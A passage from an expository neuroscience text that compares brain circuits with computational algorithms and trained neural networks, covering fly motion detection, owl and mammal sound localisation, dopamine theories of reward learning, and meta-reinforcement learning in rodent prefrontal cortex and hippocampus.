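Some doubt remains about whether the bump can rest at every angle. *In silico Interrogation of Insect Central Complex Suggests Computational Roles* points out that the recorded activity sometimes jumps, which could mean that the bump has a limited number of stable positions. Small rings are prone to this limitation. In the simplified ring, if the connections between neighbours are slightly stronger than ½ and something else limits the total activity, the bump slides back until it is centred on a neuron.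 *Maintaining and updating accurate internal representations* argues that even a handful of neurons can hold a continuous quantity accurately, but only if their connection strengths are just right.

The ring's wiring is so similar from fly to fly that it is probably innate. Locusts and bees have a variant in which the compass cells form an arc, as *Estimating orientation in natural scenes* notes. But flies have to learn how the compass lines up with what they see. In 2019 two groups found that a fly's experience of turning in a particular scene changes how visual signals affect the bump. So flies seem to inherit the procedure for adding up turns, but their use of landmarks to correct it depends partly on learning.

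### How flies see motion

A single light receptor can't detect the direction of motion, because it gives the same signal whichever way a spot of light passes over it. To detect direction, a circuit has to compare signals from at least two points at different times.

Hassenstein and Reichardt proposed a way to do this in 1956, based on how beetles turned in response to moving patterns. Take two neighbouring points, $A$ on the left and $B$ on the right. The circuit delays the signal from $A$ by a time $\tau$ and multiplies it by the current signal from $B$. It then does the reverse and subtracts:

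$$m(t) = A(t-\tau)\,B(t) - B(t-\tau)\,A(t)$$

Barlow and Levick suggested another method in 1965 to explain recordings from rabbit eyes. Here a delayed signal from one point cancels the response to the other:

$$m(t) = \max\big(0,\; B(t) - A(t-\tau)\big)$$

Suppose a spot of light takes one time step to move between the points, and the delay is also one step. Each point's signal is 1 when the spot is there and 0 otherwise.

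| Stimulus | Signals from A, steps 1 and 2 | Signals from B, steps 1 and 2 | Multiplication, total | Cancellation, total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spot moves right | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Spot moves left | 0, 1 | 1, 0 | −1 | 1 |
| Both points flash once together | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 0 | 1 |

Both methods distinguish left from right. But a circuit using the second responds as strongly to a flash as to a spot moving left, because it suppresses the response to rightward motion without boosting the response to leftward motion. An experimenter can use this difference to tell which method a circuit uses.

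The fly's direction-detecting cells are called T4 and T5. Maisak and colleagues (2013) found that T4 cells respond to moving bright edges and T5 cells to moving dark ones, with four subtypes of each for up, down, left and right. Blocking the output of T4 impaired the flies' responses to bright edges, and blocking T5 did the same for dark edges.

Wiring maps show that each T4 cell receives excitation from the centre of its patch of the visual field and inhibition from the sides. Electrical recordings from T4 cells showed fast excitation and delayed inhibition from a neighbouring point, which is consistent with inhibition cancelling excitation. Groschner and colleagues (2022) found that T4 also does something close to multiplication. One of its inhibitory inputs turns off when a bright edge arrives, and the cell then responds more strongly to excitation. Reducing the receptor that T4 needs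 for this input made the cell less selective for direction. The general scheme of delaying and comparing signals is well established, but the exact arithmetic is still debatable.

In *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*, Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues (2024) tested how well neural activity in the fly visual system can be predicted from its wiring. They built a recurrent network of 45,669 model neurons of 64 types, with about 1.5 million connections. They took the connections and the number of synapses in each from wiring maps, and used genetic data to determine whether each connection excites or inhibits. This left 734 unknown parameters, such as how quickly each type of cell responds. Without using any recordings of neural activity, they set these parameters by gradient descent, training the network to estimate motion in clips from an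 animated film.

The researchers trained 50 versions of the model and focused on the ten that performed the task best. The typical prediction of these ten for whether a cell type prefers brightening or darkening was correct for all 32 types with a known preference. The ten models also predicted that T4 would respond to moving bright edges, that T5 would respond to moving dark ones, and that their main input cells would not be selective for direction. In the most accurate group of models, T4 detected motion through fast excitation and delayed inhibition from one side, as in the real fly.

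Control experiments showed that the predictions depended on both the wiring and the training. When the researchers kept the wiring but chose the other parameters at random, the network still predicted preferences for light or dark, but it predicted preferences for direction poorly. When they trained networks using only information about which cell types connect to which, the networks predicted neural activity poorly.

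Not all 50 versions of the model learned the right mechanism. One subtype, T4c, responds to upward motion in real flies. In some models it preferred upward motion, in others downward, and in a third group it had no preference. The models with the correct preference had the lowest average error on the task, 5.297, but the error of those with the reversed preference was only 0.4% higher, at 5.316. In the reversed models, two inhibitory cell types had swapped their preferences for light and dark. If we hadn't already known T4c's preference, we would have needed a recording from one of these cells to choose confidently between the groups.

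Even the best group predicted that a brief flash of light would raise the voltage of Tm4, one of the input cells of T4 and T5, when it actually lowers it. The model also leaves out electrical synapses and the chemicals that adjust a circuit's behaviour. But it made testable predictions, such as that T4 cells with the same preferred direction strengthen one another's responses.

This method may suit the fly because each of its neurons connects to few of the others. Lappalainen and colleagues tested this with artificial networks that recognised handwritten digits. They trained a second network on the same task, giving it the first network's connections but not their strengths. The median correlation between the activity of matching neurons was 0.85 when 10% of the possible connections existed, but 0.38 when 80% did. Adding approximate information about the strengths raised it above 0.9 in all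 cases, and the fly's synapse counts provide some of this information.

The model learned its parameters from film clips, but flies apparently don't need to learn theirs. Karmeier and colleagues (2001) raised blowflies in darkness and found that neurons that receive signals from the motion detectors still developed normal responses. Training and evolution seem to have reached much the same mechanism, although the model's builders took its wiring from the fly.

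### Two ways to locate a sound

A sound from the right reaches the right ear first. In a barn owl, it reaches the left ear at most about a quarter of a millisecond later, yet owls can use this delay to catch mice in complete darkness.

In 1948 the psychologist Lloyd Jeffress proposed that a row of neurons could measure this difference. Each neuron receives a signal from both ears and fires most when the two arrive together. The signals travel along fibres of different lengths, so each neuron adds its own delays, $d_R$ for the right ear and $d_L$ for the left. If the sound reaches the right ear first by a time $\Delta$, the most active neuron is the one for which

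$$d_R - d_L = \Delta$$

When a sound reaches the right ear 100 microseconds before the left, the most active neuron is the one whose signal takes 100 microseconds longer to arrive from the right ear than from the left. The position of the most active neuron therefore indicates the direction of the sound.

Carr and Konishi (1990) found this arrangement in the barn owl's brainstem. Fibres from the two ears enter a group of neurons from opposite sides, and the farther a signal travels along a fibre, the later it arrives. Takahashi, Moiseff and Konishi (1984) had earlier injected an anaesthetic into the pathway that supplies these signals. Neurons later in the system, which each normally respond to sounds from one particular place, became less selective for time differences but remained selective for differences in loudness. Because the anaesthetic affected the expected variable and spared another,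 the result is much more informative than a general failure to locate sounds would have been.

Many researchers expected mammals to use the same method. But McAlpine, Jiang and Palmer (2001) found that many neurons in guinea pigs responded most to time differences larger than the animal's head can produce. A map of directions has no use for such neurons. Their activity does change steeply when a sound moves from one side of the midline to the other, so the brain could compare the total activity of two broad populations, each of which prefers sounds from one side:

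$$\text{position} \propto \frac{R - L}{R + L}$$

If the population that prefers the right produces 70 pulses and the other produces 30, the result is 0.4, which indicates a sound moderately far to the right. If each produces 50, the result indicates a sound straight ahead. This method uses the overall activity of two large groups of neurons, unlike the owl's, which depends on which neuron is most active.

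The mammalian account is less certain than the owl's. Brand and colleagues (2002) blocked inhibition in gerbils and found that the neurons' preferred time differences moved towards zero, which suggested that precisely timed inhibition supplies the delay. Franken and colleagues (2015) recorded from inside the cells and concluded that the cells' own electrical properties produce it. It is also unclear whether the rest of the brain adds up the activity of each population. Goodman, Benichoux and Brette (2013) calculated that the two totals contain too little information to locate sounds reliably in realistic conditions, and that a method that takes account of differences between individual neurons does much better.

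If the two-channel account is roughly right, birds and mammals use different algorithms to solve the same general problem, though the details of the problem differ. Harper and McAlpine (2004) calculated that the best arrangement depends on the size of the head and the pitch of the sound. Two separate groups of neurons work best for low sounds and small heads, while an even spread of preferred delays is better for the high sounds that owls use. The difference between owls and guinea pigs might therefore not be an accident of evolution. We could easily be wrong if we infer an animal's algorithm from another species that performs the same task.

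Owls inherit the basic circuit but adjust it through experience. In experiments by Eric Knudsen and others, young owls wore prisms that shifted everything they saw to one side. Over several weeks, their map of sounds shifted to match. The change was mainly in later stages that combine sound with vision, so the owl seems to learn which direction each measurement from the delay lines corresponds to.

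### Dopamine and the prediction error

The dopamine system contains a proposed algorithm for learning, unlike the other three circuits, where learning only makes adjustments. The algorithm is temporal-difference learning, which computer scientists developed in the 1980s. It assigns each situation, or state, $s$ a value $V(s)$, which is an estimate of the reward to come. When the animal moves to a new state $s'$ and receives a reward $r$, it calculates a prediction error and uses it to improve the estimate:

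$$\delta = r + \gamma V(s') - V(s)$$
$$V(s) \leftarrow V(s) + \alpha\delta$$

The number $\gamma$ makes later rewards count for less, and $\alpha$ is the learning rate. Suppose $\gamma$ is 0.9, $\alpha$ is 0.5, and a tone sounds at an unpredictable moment, followed by a drop of juice worth 1. The value of waiting for the tone stays at zero in this simple example.

| Trial | Value of the tone beforehand | Error at the tone | Error at the juice |
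|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Second | 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.5 |
| Third | 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.25 |
| After many trials | 1 | 0.9 | 0 |
| After many trials, juice withheld | 1 | 0.9 | −1 |

Wolfram Schultz's recordings from monkeys in the early 1990s closely resembled this table. Dopamine neurons fired in a burst when the monkeys received unexpected juice. Once the monkeys had learned that a signal came before the juice, the neurons fired at the signal instead, and paused if the juice failed to arrive. Schultz, Dayan and Montague (1997) connected these recordings to temporal-difference learning. The algorithm came first, but its inventors had not designed it to explain dopamine.

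Later experiments tested whether the bursts cause learning. If a rat already knows that a tone means sugar water, it normally learns little about a light that comes on with the tone, because it already expects the reward. Steinberg and colleagues (2013) activated dopamine neurons when the expected reward arrived, and the rats then learned about the light. This is what the theory predicts if the stimulation acts as an extra prediction error. The result doesn't show that the error is about value alone. In *Dopamine transients do not act as model-free prediction errors during associative learning*, when researchers activated rats' dopamine neurons, the rats learned which events followed a cue, but the cue itself didn't become valuable to them.

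The mechanism for this kind of learning, including the rule for calculating $\delta$, is presumably innate. The animal learns the values from experience, for example when it learns that a particular tone predicts juice.

### Optimistic and pessimistic neurons

The standard theory assumes that all dopamine neurons use the same prediction, the average reward. More recent AI systems learn the whole range of possible rewards, and often perform better as a result. *A distributional code for value in dopamine-based reinforcement learning* (Dabney, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues, 2020) proposed that the brain also learns this range.

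This takes only a small change to the algorithm. Suppose a reward is equally likely to be 0 or 10, and a neuron's prediction rises by $\alpha^+$ times a positive error and falls by $\alpha^-$ times a negative one. The prediction stops changing, on average, when

$$\alpha^+(10 - V) = \alpha^-(V - 0)$$

If $\alpha^+$ and $\alpha^-$ are equal, $V$ is 5, the average. If $\alpha^+$ is three times $\alpha^-$, $V$ is 7.5, and if $\alpha^-$ is three times $\alpha^+$, $V$ is 2.5. A reward of 5 is then lower than an optimistic neuron's prediction and higher than a pessimistic neuron's. Together, the different predictions describe the range of likely rewards.

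To test this, the researchers analysed recordings from mice that received one of seven amounts of liquid, from 0.1 to 20 microlitres, chosen at random. When the amount was 5 microlitres, 13 of 40 dopamine neurons fired significantly above their normal rate and 10 fired significantly below it. Neurons in a single mouse also differed in this way. The differences were consistent across two halves of the data, so they weren't just noise. Neurons that responded more steeply to positive errors than to negative ones tended to need a larger reward before they fired above their normal rate, as the equation predicts.

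*Distributional reinforcement learning in prefrontal cortex* later reported similar patterns in primates. Lowet and colleagues (2025) found that neurons in the striatum, a major target of dopamine, represent how variable a reward is as well as its average. When they removed the dopamine supply, the representation of variability became disorganised, but that of the average survived. The distributional theory refines the prediction-error theory, so this evidence supports the older theory too, as long as the basic signal is a prediction error.

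### Looking back from the reward

Jeong, Taylor and colleagues (2022), in *Mesolimbic dopamine release conveys causal associations*, argue that it isn't, at least not of the usual kind. In their theory, called ANCCR, an animal that gets a reward looks back in memory for events that tend to come before rewards. It stores how often the cue preceded a reward and converts this into a prediction with Bayes's rule:

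$$P(\text{reward follows cue}) = P(\text{cue preceded reward}) \times \frac{P(\text{reward})}{P(\text{cue})}$$

If a tone sounds 100 times in a session and precedes all ten rewards, the backward association, from reward to tone, is perfect, but only 10% of the tones lead to a reward. Dopamine signals whether an event is important enough for the animal to learn its causes.

The two theories make similar predictions about the classic experiments, so Jeong and colleagues designed eleven tests in which they differ. In the simplest, mice that had never been in an experiment received drops of sugar water at random, about 12 seconds apart on average. The first drops should be the most surprising, so the prediction-error theory predicts that dopamine will start high and decline slightly. Instead, it rose in every mouse. The mice eagerly licked up the drops from the start, so they didn't have to learn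 that sugar was good.

In another test, after mice had learned that sugar came 3 seconds after a tone, the researchers increased the delay to 9 seconds. The dopamine response hardly changed, although the tone's value should fall when the reward is farther away. The researchers also suppressed dopamine neurons between the second of two cues and the reward. All the mice still learned, although under the standard theory the suppression should have prevented learning about the first cue.

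These results conflict with the usual versions of temporal-difference learning, but the theory's predictions depend on how the animal divides its experience into states. Jeong and colleagues concede that they can't rule out every possible division. They see the freedom to choose a division as a weakness, because it makes the theory hard to refute. Researchers have much the same freedom when they choose a mapping between a network and an algorithm. Jeong and colleagues also measured dopamine in only one part of the brain, although they chose the part where the evidence for prediction errors had been strongest.

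Defenders of temporal-difference learning replied that no model explains every observation. *Does a new theory of dopamine replace the classic model?*, a commentary in The Transmitter, adds that variants of the algorithm have done extremely well in AI, which counts against the claim that the retrospective method is a better way to learn. That is a fair point about the algorithm's usefulness, but it does not show that the brain uses the algorithm.

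The more important reply was an experiment in *Prospective contingency explains behavior and dopamine signals during associative learning* (2025), in which Qian, Burrell and colleagues gave trained mice extra rewards between trials. When the extra rewards came without warning, the mice licked less in response to the original cue, and the cue produced less dopamine. When another cue came before the extra rewards, neither response changed. The extra rewards weaken the backward association in both cases, so ANCCR as it stood gave no reason to expect the difference. A temporal-difference model could explain the result if it treated the time between trials as a state with its own value. Rewards that come without warning make waiting more valuable, so the original cue is less of an improvement. In the example above, if the value of waiting rose from 0 to 0.3, the error at the tone would fall from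 0.9 to 0.6.

A third experiment came from the group behind ANCCR. In *Memory erasure by dopamine-gated retrospective learning*, Jeong, Zsembik and colleagues (2026) suggest that mice partly treat two cues for the same reward as one cue. This would protect the original association when a second cue announces the extra rewards. ANCCR can explain the 2025 result with this assumption, but the original theory did not include it, so both sides have now added an assumption to make their theory fit the data.

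Their new results are harder to explain in other ways. Mice learned that two tones, A and B, each led to sugar half the time. One group then heard tone A repeatedly without sugar until they stopped licking in response to it. A second group had the same training, but with rewarded B trials mixed in. Next, neither tone brought sugar for a period, and then both tones were rewarded again. The first group resumed licking to tone A within a few trials, so they must have kept the memory. The second group relearned as slowly as they had first learned, and 40% of them never relearned. According to ANCCR, rewards without tone A had erased the memory that A comes before sugar. When the researchers suppressed dopamine in other mice at the moment of those rewards, the memory survived.

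Some prediction-error theories say that mice in such experiments infer that the situation has changed and store a new memory alongside the old one. One such model reproduced the difference between the two groups but not the effect of suppressing dopamine. The researchers therefore separated the two stages. Mice first heard tone A without sugar for five days and stopped responding, and on later days they heard only tone B, with sugar half the time. If they had stored a separate memory during the first stage, the later rewards should not have affected the old one, but the mice relearned tone A slowly. This is good evidence that rewards can weaken the memory of a cue that is no longer present. The work is a preprint from the group that proposed the theory, so replication by another laboratory would make the evidence more convincing.

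ANCCR also predicts that animals need far fewer rewards to learn when the rewards are spread out. With the values that best fitted the data in *Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning*, the group's equation gives a learning rate of about 1.2% per reward when rewards are a minute apart, and about 11% when they are ten minutes apart. The standard algorithm has no such rule, although one could add a variable learning rate to it.

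The theories may be closer than the dispute suggests. The Transmitter's *Reward learning algorithm hardwired into dopamine circuit* covers a study that traces the temporal-difference (TD) calculation to the wiring of the dopamine system. Naoshige Uchida, a leading defender of prediction errors, said that he was not claiming "all reward learning is totally dependent on TD learning or even dopamine". Vijay Namboodiri, who proposed ANCCR, replied that the findings don't entirely rule out his model, which also compares the value of the current state with that of the previous one. Dopamine neurons could therefore calculate this kind of difference even if the animal learns its predictions by looking back from rewards.

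## Learning procedures that mammals acquire

The rival theories of dopamine each describe a way of learning from rewards that animals probably inherit. The 2016 work on frozen networks suggested that such learning might also build a second, faster learning procedure from an animal's experience. Researchers have since looked for such a procedure in mice and rats.

### A second learner in the prefrontal cortex

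In 2018 Wang, Kurth-Nelson and Botvinick started from a puzzle about the brain. According to the standard theory, dopamine teaches an animal by changing the strength of its synapses. Yet neurons in the prefrontal cortex also keep track of recent choices, recent rewards and the current value of each option, and they do so in their activity. The brain therefore seems to have two systems for the same job. The researchers proposed that one builds the other under three conditions:

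1. The prefrontal cortex and the deeper regions it connects with work as a recurrent network, which receives information about the animal's last action and reward.
2. Dopamine carries prediction errors, which adjust the synapses of this network.
3. The animal faces a series of related tasks instead of a single one.

Earlier research supported each condition. The new claim was that the conditions together are enough to produce a learning procedure in the network's activity. To test it, the researchers trained recurrent networks much as in 2016, with prediction errors in the role of dopamine, and again froze the weights before every test. The networks consisted of LSTM units, which have gates that control what they store.

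The fast learning procedure can differ from the slow one that created it. When the chances of reward change often, a learner should give more weight to recent results. People do this, and so did the frozen networks. The networks' learning rates were higher when the chances changed often than when they were steady, and were orders of magnitude above the rate of 0.00005 used to train their weights.

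The "two-step task" tests whether a learner makes use of how a task works. We can picture it as two buttons that lead to two rooms. The left button leads to room A 80% of the time and to room B otherwise, and the right button does the reverse. In the simulation, one room gave a reward 90% of the time and the other 10%, and the rooms occasionally swapped. When B is the better room, the chances of a reward are

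$$\text{left: } 0.8\times0.1+0.2\times0.9=0.26 \qquad \text{right: } 0.8\times0.9+0.2\times0.1=0.74$$

Suppose a player presses left, happens to land in B and gets a reward. A "model-free" learner, which repeats rewarded actions, will press left again. A "model-based" learner, which uses the odds of reaching each room, will press right, because that is more likely to lead to B.

The frozen networks followed the model-based pattern, although a model-free method had trained them. Rats show the same pattern, while people tend to show a mixture of the model-based and model-free patterns. The networks' choices depended on several past trials, not just the last one. But the odds of reaching each room never changed, so training could have stored the right response to each sequence of results in the weights, without the networks having to predict where a button would lead before pressing it.

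The second test came from the psychologist Harry Harlow, who in 1949 gave monkeys a choice between two unfamiliar objects, one of which always covered food. After six trials, he replaced both objects. With enough practice, the monkeys chose correctly from the second trial on, because they could work out from the first trial which object covered the food. Wang and colleagues gave networks a version with pictures on a simulated screen, and tested them on pictures they had never seen. The best networks also needed only one trial, but just 14 of the 50 reached this level, and the published learning curves average those 14. Some of the others may have failed for unrelated reasons, since the networks also had to learn to keep facing the screen.

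The theory also explains why dopamine responses seem to reflect more information than the standard account allows. In one experiment with monkeys, only one of two targets brought juice, and the targets sometimes swapped roles. As soon as a monkey found that one target had changed, its dopamine response to the other target changed as well, before the monkey had any new experience of that target. The simulated prediction errors changed in the same way. Each error depends partly on the network's prediction, so anything the network has learned about the task affects the error.

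Dopamine may also be one of the signals that carry information about recent rewards to the prefrontal cortex. Rats come to avoid a lever if an experimenter suppresses their dopamine when the lever delivers food. Researchers usually conclude that the missing dopamine changed the rats' synapses. Wang and colleagues got a similar change in behavior from a network with fixed weights by altering the prediction error it received as input. Experiments that stimulate or suppress dopamine therefore can't show on their own which kind of learning they have affected.

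### Blocking plasticity in mice

If the theory is right, an animal should need changes in its prefrontal synapses to become a good learner, but not to learn quickly once it is one. Hattori, Hedrick and colleagues tested this in mice in *Meta-reinforcement learning via orbitofrontal cortex* (2023). The orbitofrontal cortex is the part of the prefrontal cortex behind the eyes.

The mice chose between two spouts by licking left or right. On each trial, one spout had a 60% chance of being loaded with water and the other a 10% chance. In some blocks, the chances were 52.5% and 17.5%. The better side changed every 60 to 80 trials without warning. Over many daily sessions, the mice got better at following these changes, and their choices came to depend more on which side had recently given water.

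The researchers used an engineered protein that works only under blue light to block lasting changes in synapses. It inhibits CaMKII, an enzyme that synapses need to grow stronger, but leaves earlier changes in place. Five mice had this protein in their orbitofrontal cortex, and five littermates had a harmless fluorescent protein there instead. All ten received light in the region for three seconds after every choice, for 30 sessions. The person who trained them did not know which mice had which protein.

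During the first five sessions the groups performed alike. After that the controls did better, both at choosing the better side and at using recent rewards. The treated mice still improved, but more slowly. The light did not seem to harm the neurons, which fired normally even after 30 sessions.

The researchers then trained another five mice without the block until their performance was stable, which took at least 17 days. They applied the block on ten days, alternating with ten days without it, and found no detectable difference. The expert mice kept adjusting whenever the better side changed.

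The simplest explanation for both results is that synapses in the orbitofrontal cortex help build the ability over weeks, while something else makes the adjustments from trial to trial. If the mice followed each change by strengthening and weakening these synapses, the block should have left the experts stuck with old preferences. If the light had merely distracted the mice or disabled the region, it should have affected the experts too.

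To test whether activity in the orbitofrontal cortex played this role, Hattori and colleagues silenced the region between choices on about 13% of trials. On those trials, expert mice largely stopped using past rewards and relied instead on a preference for one side, which drifted slowly from day to day.

The researchers also trained five recurrent networks on the same task. They used ordinary units instead of LSTM units, because neurons have no comparable gates, and allowed the weights to change only between sessions of 500 trials.

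| Intervention | Networks | Mice |
|---|---|---|
| Prevent lasting changes during training | Cannot improve, by design | Improve more slowly |
| Prevent lasting changes after training | Still adjust from trial to trial | Still adjust from trial to trial |
| Silence activity before a choice | Use past rewards less | Largely stop using past rewards |

The networks' fast learning took place in their activity partly because the researchers did not let the weights change on every trial. If they had, the networks would have learned to rely on those changes instead. Nobody imposed such a schedule on the mice, so the agreement in the middle row was in doubt only for them.

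The experiment blocked only one kind of plasticity in one region, so the experts might have used short-lived changes in the same synapses, or lasting changes elsewhere. The striatum is an obvious candidate, since dopamine is thought to change synapses there. With five mice, the experiment could also have missed a small effect.

The mice's use of past rewards largely returned within a few trials after silencing, which also suggests that the running record of rewards did not exist only in the activity of the orbitofrontal cortex. Silencing both sides of the region for several seconds should have erased a record held only in that activity. Some other part of the brain, or some slower process in the region itself, must have preserved the record.

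### Water left uncollected

The mice and the networks did not learn the same procedure. Once a spout was loaded, its water stayed there until the mouse licked that spout, so a neglected spout became steadily more likely to hold water. If a spout has a chance $A$ of being loaded on each trial, and the mouse has chosen the other one $n$ times in a row, the chance that water is now waiting there is

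$$P = 1-(1-A)^{n+1}$$

After eight choices of the 60% side, the 10% side holds water with probability $1-0.9^9$, or about 0.61, so it is then the better choice. In the blocks with 52.5% and 17.5%, this takes only three choices.

The networks learned this and tended to switch sides regardless of rewards. The mice did not, and mostly kept to the side with the higher chance of being loaded. This is surprising because they had received water only for switching sides during about two weeks of preliminary training, so they already had some practice at a habit that would have helped them in the main task.

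The networks and the mice also represented value differently. In both, activity came to carry more information about the value of the option just chosen and about the total value of both options, and this encoding became more stable. But information about the difference in value between the options, which should determine the choice, increased in the networks and not detectably in the mice. So the experiments support the idea that both divide learning into slow and fast parts, but not that they use the same algorithm for the fast part.

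### Does the region choose or learn?

Miller, Botvinick and Brody's conclusion in *Value representations in the rodent orbitofrontal cortex drive learning, not choice* (2022) is hard to reconcile with the mouse experiments. Botvinick also worked on the 2018 theory.

In most tasks, an animal learns about the same things it chooses between, so a neuron that represents the value of the left spout could be involved in either learning or choosing. In the two-step task, a rat chooses between two ports in the first step, but learns how often water comes from two other ports in the second step, where it has no choice. Miller and colleagues could therefore test whether neurons represent the value of the ports the rat chooses or the ports it learns about.

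Recordings from the orbitofrontal cortex of six rats captured 477 units, each a single neuron or a small group. The value of the second-step port affected the firing of 36% of the units. The firing of only 7% varied with the difference in value between the first-step ports, and that of 13% varied with the value of the port the rat had chosen.

The researchers then used light to silence the region in nine other rats. Silencing it while the rat was at the second-step port made the next choice less consistent with planning, but silencing it from the end of that period until the next choice had no detectable effect.

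To find out what the silencing had disrupted, they damaged a computer model of the rats' behaviour in three different ways. In the model, the new value of a port depends on its old value $V$, the latest reward $R$ and the average reward for choosing at random, $\bar V$:

$$V \leftarrow aV + bR + (1-a-b)\bar V$$

Suppose $a$, $b$ and $\bar V$ are all 0.5. If two ports have old values of 0.8 and 0.2 and get the same result, the first port's new value will be 0.3 higher than the second's. If damage reduces $a$ to 0.1, the gap shrinks to 0.06, but a reward still raises the new value by 0.5. This kind of damage therefore weakens the influence of earlier trials but not that of the latest one. Damage to $b$ weakens the influence of the latest reward, and damage to the choice process weakens the influence of all trials.

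The rats' behavior matched the first pattern. When the region was silent, the latest result still affected their next choice normally, but the results of the two trials before it had less influence. Miller and colleagues concluded that the orbitofrontal cortex supplies the old value to a learning process elsewhere in the brain.

Differences between the tasks could explain part of the conflict. The mouse task doesn't separate the value of a choice from the value of an outcome. In the main test, Hattori and colleagues also began silencing the region soon after the mouse got its result, when learning may still have been under way. A learning process would also need the signal that strengthened in their mice, which was the value of the option just chosen.

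Two of their results are harder to explain in this way. Silencing the region only in the last two seconds or so before a choice, at least five seconds after the previous outcome, also made mice rely less on past rewards. The mice also largely recovered on later trials, whereas disrupted learning should have had a lasting effect. Miller and colleagues suggest that the region may help revise an animal's plans, after the outcome in some tasks and just before the choice in others. That could reconcile the two studies, but so could a difference between mice and rats. Silencing the region in mice during the two-step task, with the same timing as in the rats, would help decide between these explanations.

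The disagreement affects the theory because Wang and colleagues mostly treated the prefrontal cortex as a single network that both chooses actions and predicts rewards. Hattori and colleagues think that the orbitofrontal cortex at least chooses actions, while Miller and colleagues' rat experiments suggest that it makes predictions for a learner elsewhere. A fast learning procedure spread over several regions would be compatible with both views, but it would also be harder to refute, since supporters could explain a negative result in one region by saying that another region does the learning. Miller and colleagues also did not block plasticity, so we can't tell from their experiment whether the learner they propose uses activity or synapses.

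### A change in the response to reward

A stricter test would show an animal changing how it learns from a reward, rather than paying more attention to rewards in general. The preprint *Meta-learning is expressed through altered prefrontal cortical dynamics* (Sun, Comrie and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to this. Four rats searched for rewards in a maze with three patches of two ports each. At first, rats could do well by returning to wherever they had recently found rewards. Under a new rule introduced later, the chance of a reward at a patch's ports fell with each visit while the rat stayed in that patch, and recovered only when the rat went to another one.

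Over thousands of trials, the rats learned to leave a good patch for a brief visit to a poorer one and then return. They often went back even when the poorer patch had just rewarded them. The researchers used each rat's choices to estimate how much it allowed for depletion, expressed as the factor by which the chance of reward shrinks. The estimate started near 1, which means no allowance, and fell to close to the true value of 0.8.

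Activity in the medial prefrontal cortex changed too. Early on, a reward and the lack of one shifted the overall pattern of activity in opposite directions. Later, both shifted it towards the pattern that came before leaving the patch. The pattern also began to reset when the rats moved to a new patch, before they knew whether they would be rewarded there. Individual neurons carried about as much information about value as before, so the change was in how the population's activity developed over time.

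This fits the prediction that slow learning reshapes a faster procedure in prefrontal activity. But the recordings don't show whether the new dynamics depended on changes in prefrontal synapses, or whether the rats needed those dynamics to follow the rule. Another interpretation is that the rats kept their old way of learning and learned that patches in the maze run out and recover. In the 2018 theory, these two interpretations may not differ sharply, since the network stores its knowledge of a task and its procedure for learning in the same weights.

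Evidence from people is more indirect. *Learning to select computations in recurrent neural circuits* (2026) reports that an agent trained by meta-reinforcement learning reproduced the dynamics of human brain activity in a planning task. People in the task worked out the value of moving around a loop of nine objects. The resemblance can show that the theory is workable, but not that people acquired their procedure the way the agent did.

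The role of dopamine also needs a direct test. Wang and colleagues predicted that disrupting an animal's dopamine signals during its first training on the two-step task would interfere with learning to make model-based choices. Hattori and colleagues blocked synaptic changes without manipulating dopamine, so their result supports a slow learning process in the orbitofrontal cortex but doesn't establish what drives it.

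### The hippocampus as a state machine

To respond quickly, an animal also has to know which situation it is in, and different situations can look the same. A combination lock has a simple version of this problem. Pressing 7 should have one effect if the previous digit was right and another if it was wrong, so the lock needs a different internal state for each case. This makes the lock a state machine, which is a system with a set of states and rules for moving between them.

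Sun, Winnubst and colleagues (2025), in *Learning produces an orthogonalized state machine in the hippocampus*, watched something like this develop in 11 mice. Each mouse ran along a virtual corridor with two reward zones. A pattern on the walls near the start showed whether the near or far zone would provide water. The two kinds of trial otherwise looked identical, and similar-looking grey stretches separated the landmarks, so the mouse had to remember the pattern after running past it.

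The mice first licked everywhere, then in both reward zones, then in both only until they got water, and finally only in the correct zone. Meanwhile, the researchers recorded several thousand neurons in each mouse's hippocampus, following many of the same cells for weeks. The mouse's position alone did not explain how the neurons fired in this task. For more than 20 years after the discovery of place cells, researchers had tried to explain nearly all of those cells' firing by the animal's position, as Bingman (2025) recalls in *Emergence of orthogonal hippocampal representations during spatial learning*.

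In most mice, the grey stretches at first produced similar patterns of activity. Within about three sessions, the patterns for different stretches of the same corridor had become much less alike. The patterns for the same place on near and far trials then separated too, usually first just before the far zone and later just before the near zone. Eventually they were nearly orthogonal, meaning that they barely overlapped. The patterns for the start and end of the corridor stayed similar on both kinds of trial, which makes sense because a mouse that has collected its water can't know which kind of trial will come next.

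The researchers compared this sequence with several computer models. A clone-structured causal graph matched it best. This model gives each sight several possible hidden states and learns from experience which state tends to follow which. The same grey wall can therefore have different states depending on which pattern came before it. The model reproduced both the final patterns and the order in which they separated. Some recurrent networks reached similar final patterns through different intermediate stages, while LSTM networks and transformers did not naturally produce patterns like those in the mice.

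Recordings from expert mice alone could not have distinguished the best model from the recurrent networks that reached the same end result, so the course of learning was a more demanding test. But the mice varied, and some had clearly different patterns for the two kinds of trial from the beginning. The match also doesn't prove that synapses in the hippocampus follow the model's learning rule, because another rule might separate the patterns in the same order.

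The failure of LSTM networks counts against treating them as general models of the brain, but it doesn't refute the 2018 theory, which used them to represent a different region. Wang and colleagues also said that their effect requires only recurrent connections, not LSTM gates, and the results from Hattori and colleagues' ordinary networks support this.

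## Trained networks and animals compared directly

A resemblance between a network and an animal performing the same task is more informative if we know what each possible solution would look like. Researchers have worked this out for one kind of decision, in which a rule determines which part of the evidence counts.

### Three ways to ignore a tone

Pagan, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Individual variability of neural computations underlying flexible decisions*, trained rats to judge 1.3-second series of about 52 tones. Each tone was high or low and came from a speaker on the left or the right. Under the location rule, the rat had to turn towards the side that had played more tones. Under the pitch rule, it had to turn right if most tones were high and left if most were low. For example, if 30 of 52 tones came from the left and 35 were high, the correct turn was left under the location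 rule and right under the pitch rule.

A cue at the start of each trial indicated which rule applied. Most rats took two to five months to learn the task, and then adjusted within four trials when the rule changed. The researchers recorded 3,495 neurons in the frontal cortex of seven rats. The activity reflected both the location and the pitch of the tones, whichever rule applied. Irrelevant information therefore reached this region, so the brain could not have relied only on blocking it earlier to keep it from influencing the choice.

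We can picture the activity of all these neurons at one moment as a point in a space with one axis per neuron. As a rat listened, the part of the activity that predicted its choice moved along a nearly straight line, one way for left and the other for right. This line, which Pagan and colleagues call the choice axis, pointed in almost the same direction under both rules.

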